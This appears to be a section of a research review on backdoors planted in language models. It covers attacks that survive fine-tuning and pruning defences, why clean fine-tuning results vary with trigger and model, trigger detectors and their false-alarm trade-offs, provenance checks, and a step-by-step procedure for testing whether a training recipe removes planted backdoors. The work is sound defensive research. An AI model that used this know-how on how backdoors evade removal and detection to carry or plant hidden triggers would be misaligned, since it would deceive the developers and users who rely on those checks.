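Removal methods do worse against attackers who prepare for them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, planted a backdoor in eight language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It withstood all seven defences they tried, with an average attack success rate above 90%. The five older attacks they compared it with were either weak from the start or failed against some of the defences. For example, the success rate of Cao and colleagues' long-trigger backdoor fell from 97.1% to 14.4% in Llama 3.1-8B.

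The backdoor's location in the network also matters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of EmbedX, an attack on a language model's word embeddings. The backdoor resisted a detector and three methods meant to suppress or remove it, including one that prunes weights after fine-tuning. The survey suggests that defenders inspect the embeddings directly for unusual entries, since these methods mostly act on later layers.

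### How fine-tuning can be enough and backdoors can persist

Sha and colleagues studied different attacks from those in much of the research on persistence, which is why their paper's title seems to contradict that research. Five of the six attacks they tested date from a period when attackers mainly tried to make triggers effective or hard to notice. The sixth, BadEncoder, assumes that the user freezes the network's encoder. When Sha and colleagues trained the whole network instead, BadEncoder's ASR fell from 99.8% to 12.7% after one pass. Pham and colleagues designed their backdoors to survive clean fine-tuning, and on the same CIFAR-10 images these kept an ASR of 100% even after a stronger fine-tuning recipe.

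The fine-tuning recipes also differ. Sha and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning is often not enough to remove a backdoor, so they developed super-fine-tuning. It works well for a small image classifier whose owner has thousands of labelled images for its only task. If a high learning rate damages the classifier, training on those images can repair it.

The owner of a large language model usually has no comparable dataset. Fine-tuning data for one product covers only a small part of what the model can do, so a learning rate high enough to erase a backdoor may also erase abilities that the owner cannot restore. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the learning rate that quickly suppressed the backdoors also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

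Even the same recipe can give opposite results, depending on the trigger and the model. In Lin and colleagues' tests, clean SFT on Mistral-7B cut the ASR to 1.6% when the trigger was a single word but left it at 100% when the trigger was a passage. On Llama 3-8B, the ASR for the same single word was still 79% after clean SFT. Anyone who tested only one of the two Mistral triggers would conclude either that fine-tuning works or that it is useless. Likewise, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned away a backdoor, but their result is little evidence about backdoors planted in other ways.

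### Detection and provenance

A developer who cannot be sure of removing a backdoor can try to detect triggers while the model is in use. BadActs, a detector from 2024, records each neuron's usual range of activation on clean inputs and flags an input if too many neurons fall outside their range. When Cui and colleagues tested BadActs on the P-Trojan backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B, it caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones.

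That false-alarm rate is a serious problem when triggers are rare. If one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, the detector would flag about 1,000 harmless inputs for each triggered one. Blocking every flagged input would make the product unusable, and there would be too many to check by hand.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but can miss most triggers. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues set the threshold on BadActs' score to flag about 5% of clean film reviews. BadActs missed 0.3% of reviews with a BadNets trigger in BERT, but about 83% in two language models with 3 billion parameters. Their own detector, which also measures how an input's representation changes from layer to layer, missed 0.4% in one of the larger models and 32% in the other. A detector's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

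Developers can also check where a model came from. Kurita and colleagues recommend comparing the model file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the original publisher gives. This exposes a poisoned copy on an unofficial site. The check does not help if the publisher planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

For classifiers, Kurita and colleagues suggest a simple search for triggers. The developer adds each word in the vocabulary to a sample of texts and measures how often it flips the label. A rare word with a very high flip rate is suspicious. The triggers stood out clearly in their sentiment and toxicity models but less so in the spam model, where the backdoor was weaker. The search is also impractical for longer triggers, since BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries makes roughly 900 million ordered pairs.

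### Testing a recipe with planted backdoors

A developer can test how well a planned training recipe removes backdoors by planting harmless ones in a model and then training it with that recipe. The methods and failures in this research suggest the following procedure.

1. **Plant several kinds of backdoor.** Use copies of the model that will never reach users, and choose a harmless target behaviour, such as an odd but fixed phrase. Vary the type of trigger and the strength of the backdoor, and include at least one backdoor designed to persist. Train an unpoisoned copy in the same way as a control.
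2. **Test before clean training.** Measure the ASR, the false triggering rate and performance on ordinary tasks. As Zhan and colleagues did, pair each triggered input with the same input without the trigger. A backdoor that hardly works at this point cannot show whether the recipe removes backdoors.
3. **Run the real recipe and test along the way.** Use the data, learning rate, replay and RL planned for the product. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets out a test at five points between 5,000 and 75,000 steps of clean training. Several measurements are useful because the ASR can fall and then rise again.
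4. **Use enough inputs and attempts.** If none of 100 triggered inputs sets off the backdoor, the true rate could still be about 3%. With 1,000 inputs the limit is about 0.3%. For a model that chooses its words partly at random, run each input many times.
5. **Look for other responses to the trigger.** If the copy has more than one planted backdoor, check whether one trigger now sets off another's behaviour. Counting only the original behaviour would make a rerouted backdoor look erased.
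6. **Try to bring the backdoor back.** Train the cleaned copy on more clean data, then separately on data with a few poisoned examples. Compare how quickly the trigger starts to work in this copy and in the control.
7. **Repeat and compare recipes.** Use several random seeds, then try changes such as a higher learning rate, new data or no replay. Record what each change costs in ordinary performance.

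The test shows how well the recipe works, not whether a particular downloaded model is safe. A real poisoner may use a kind of backdoor the developer did not think to plant. Planting backdoors in a suspect model can also weaken or reroute one that is already there, as it did in Huang and colleagues' agents. The developer should therefore apply the chosen recipe to an untouched copy of the model.
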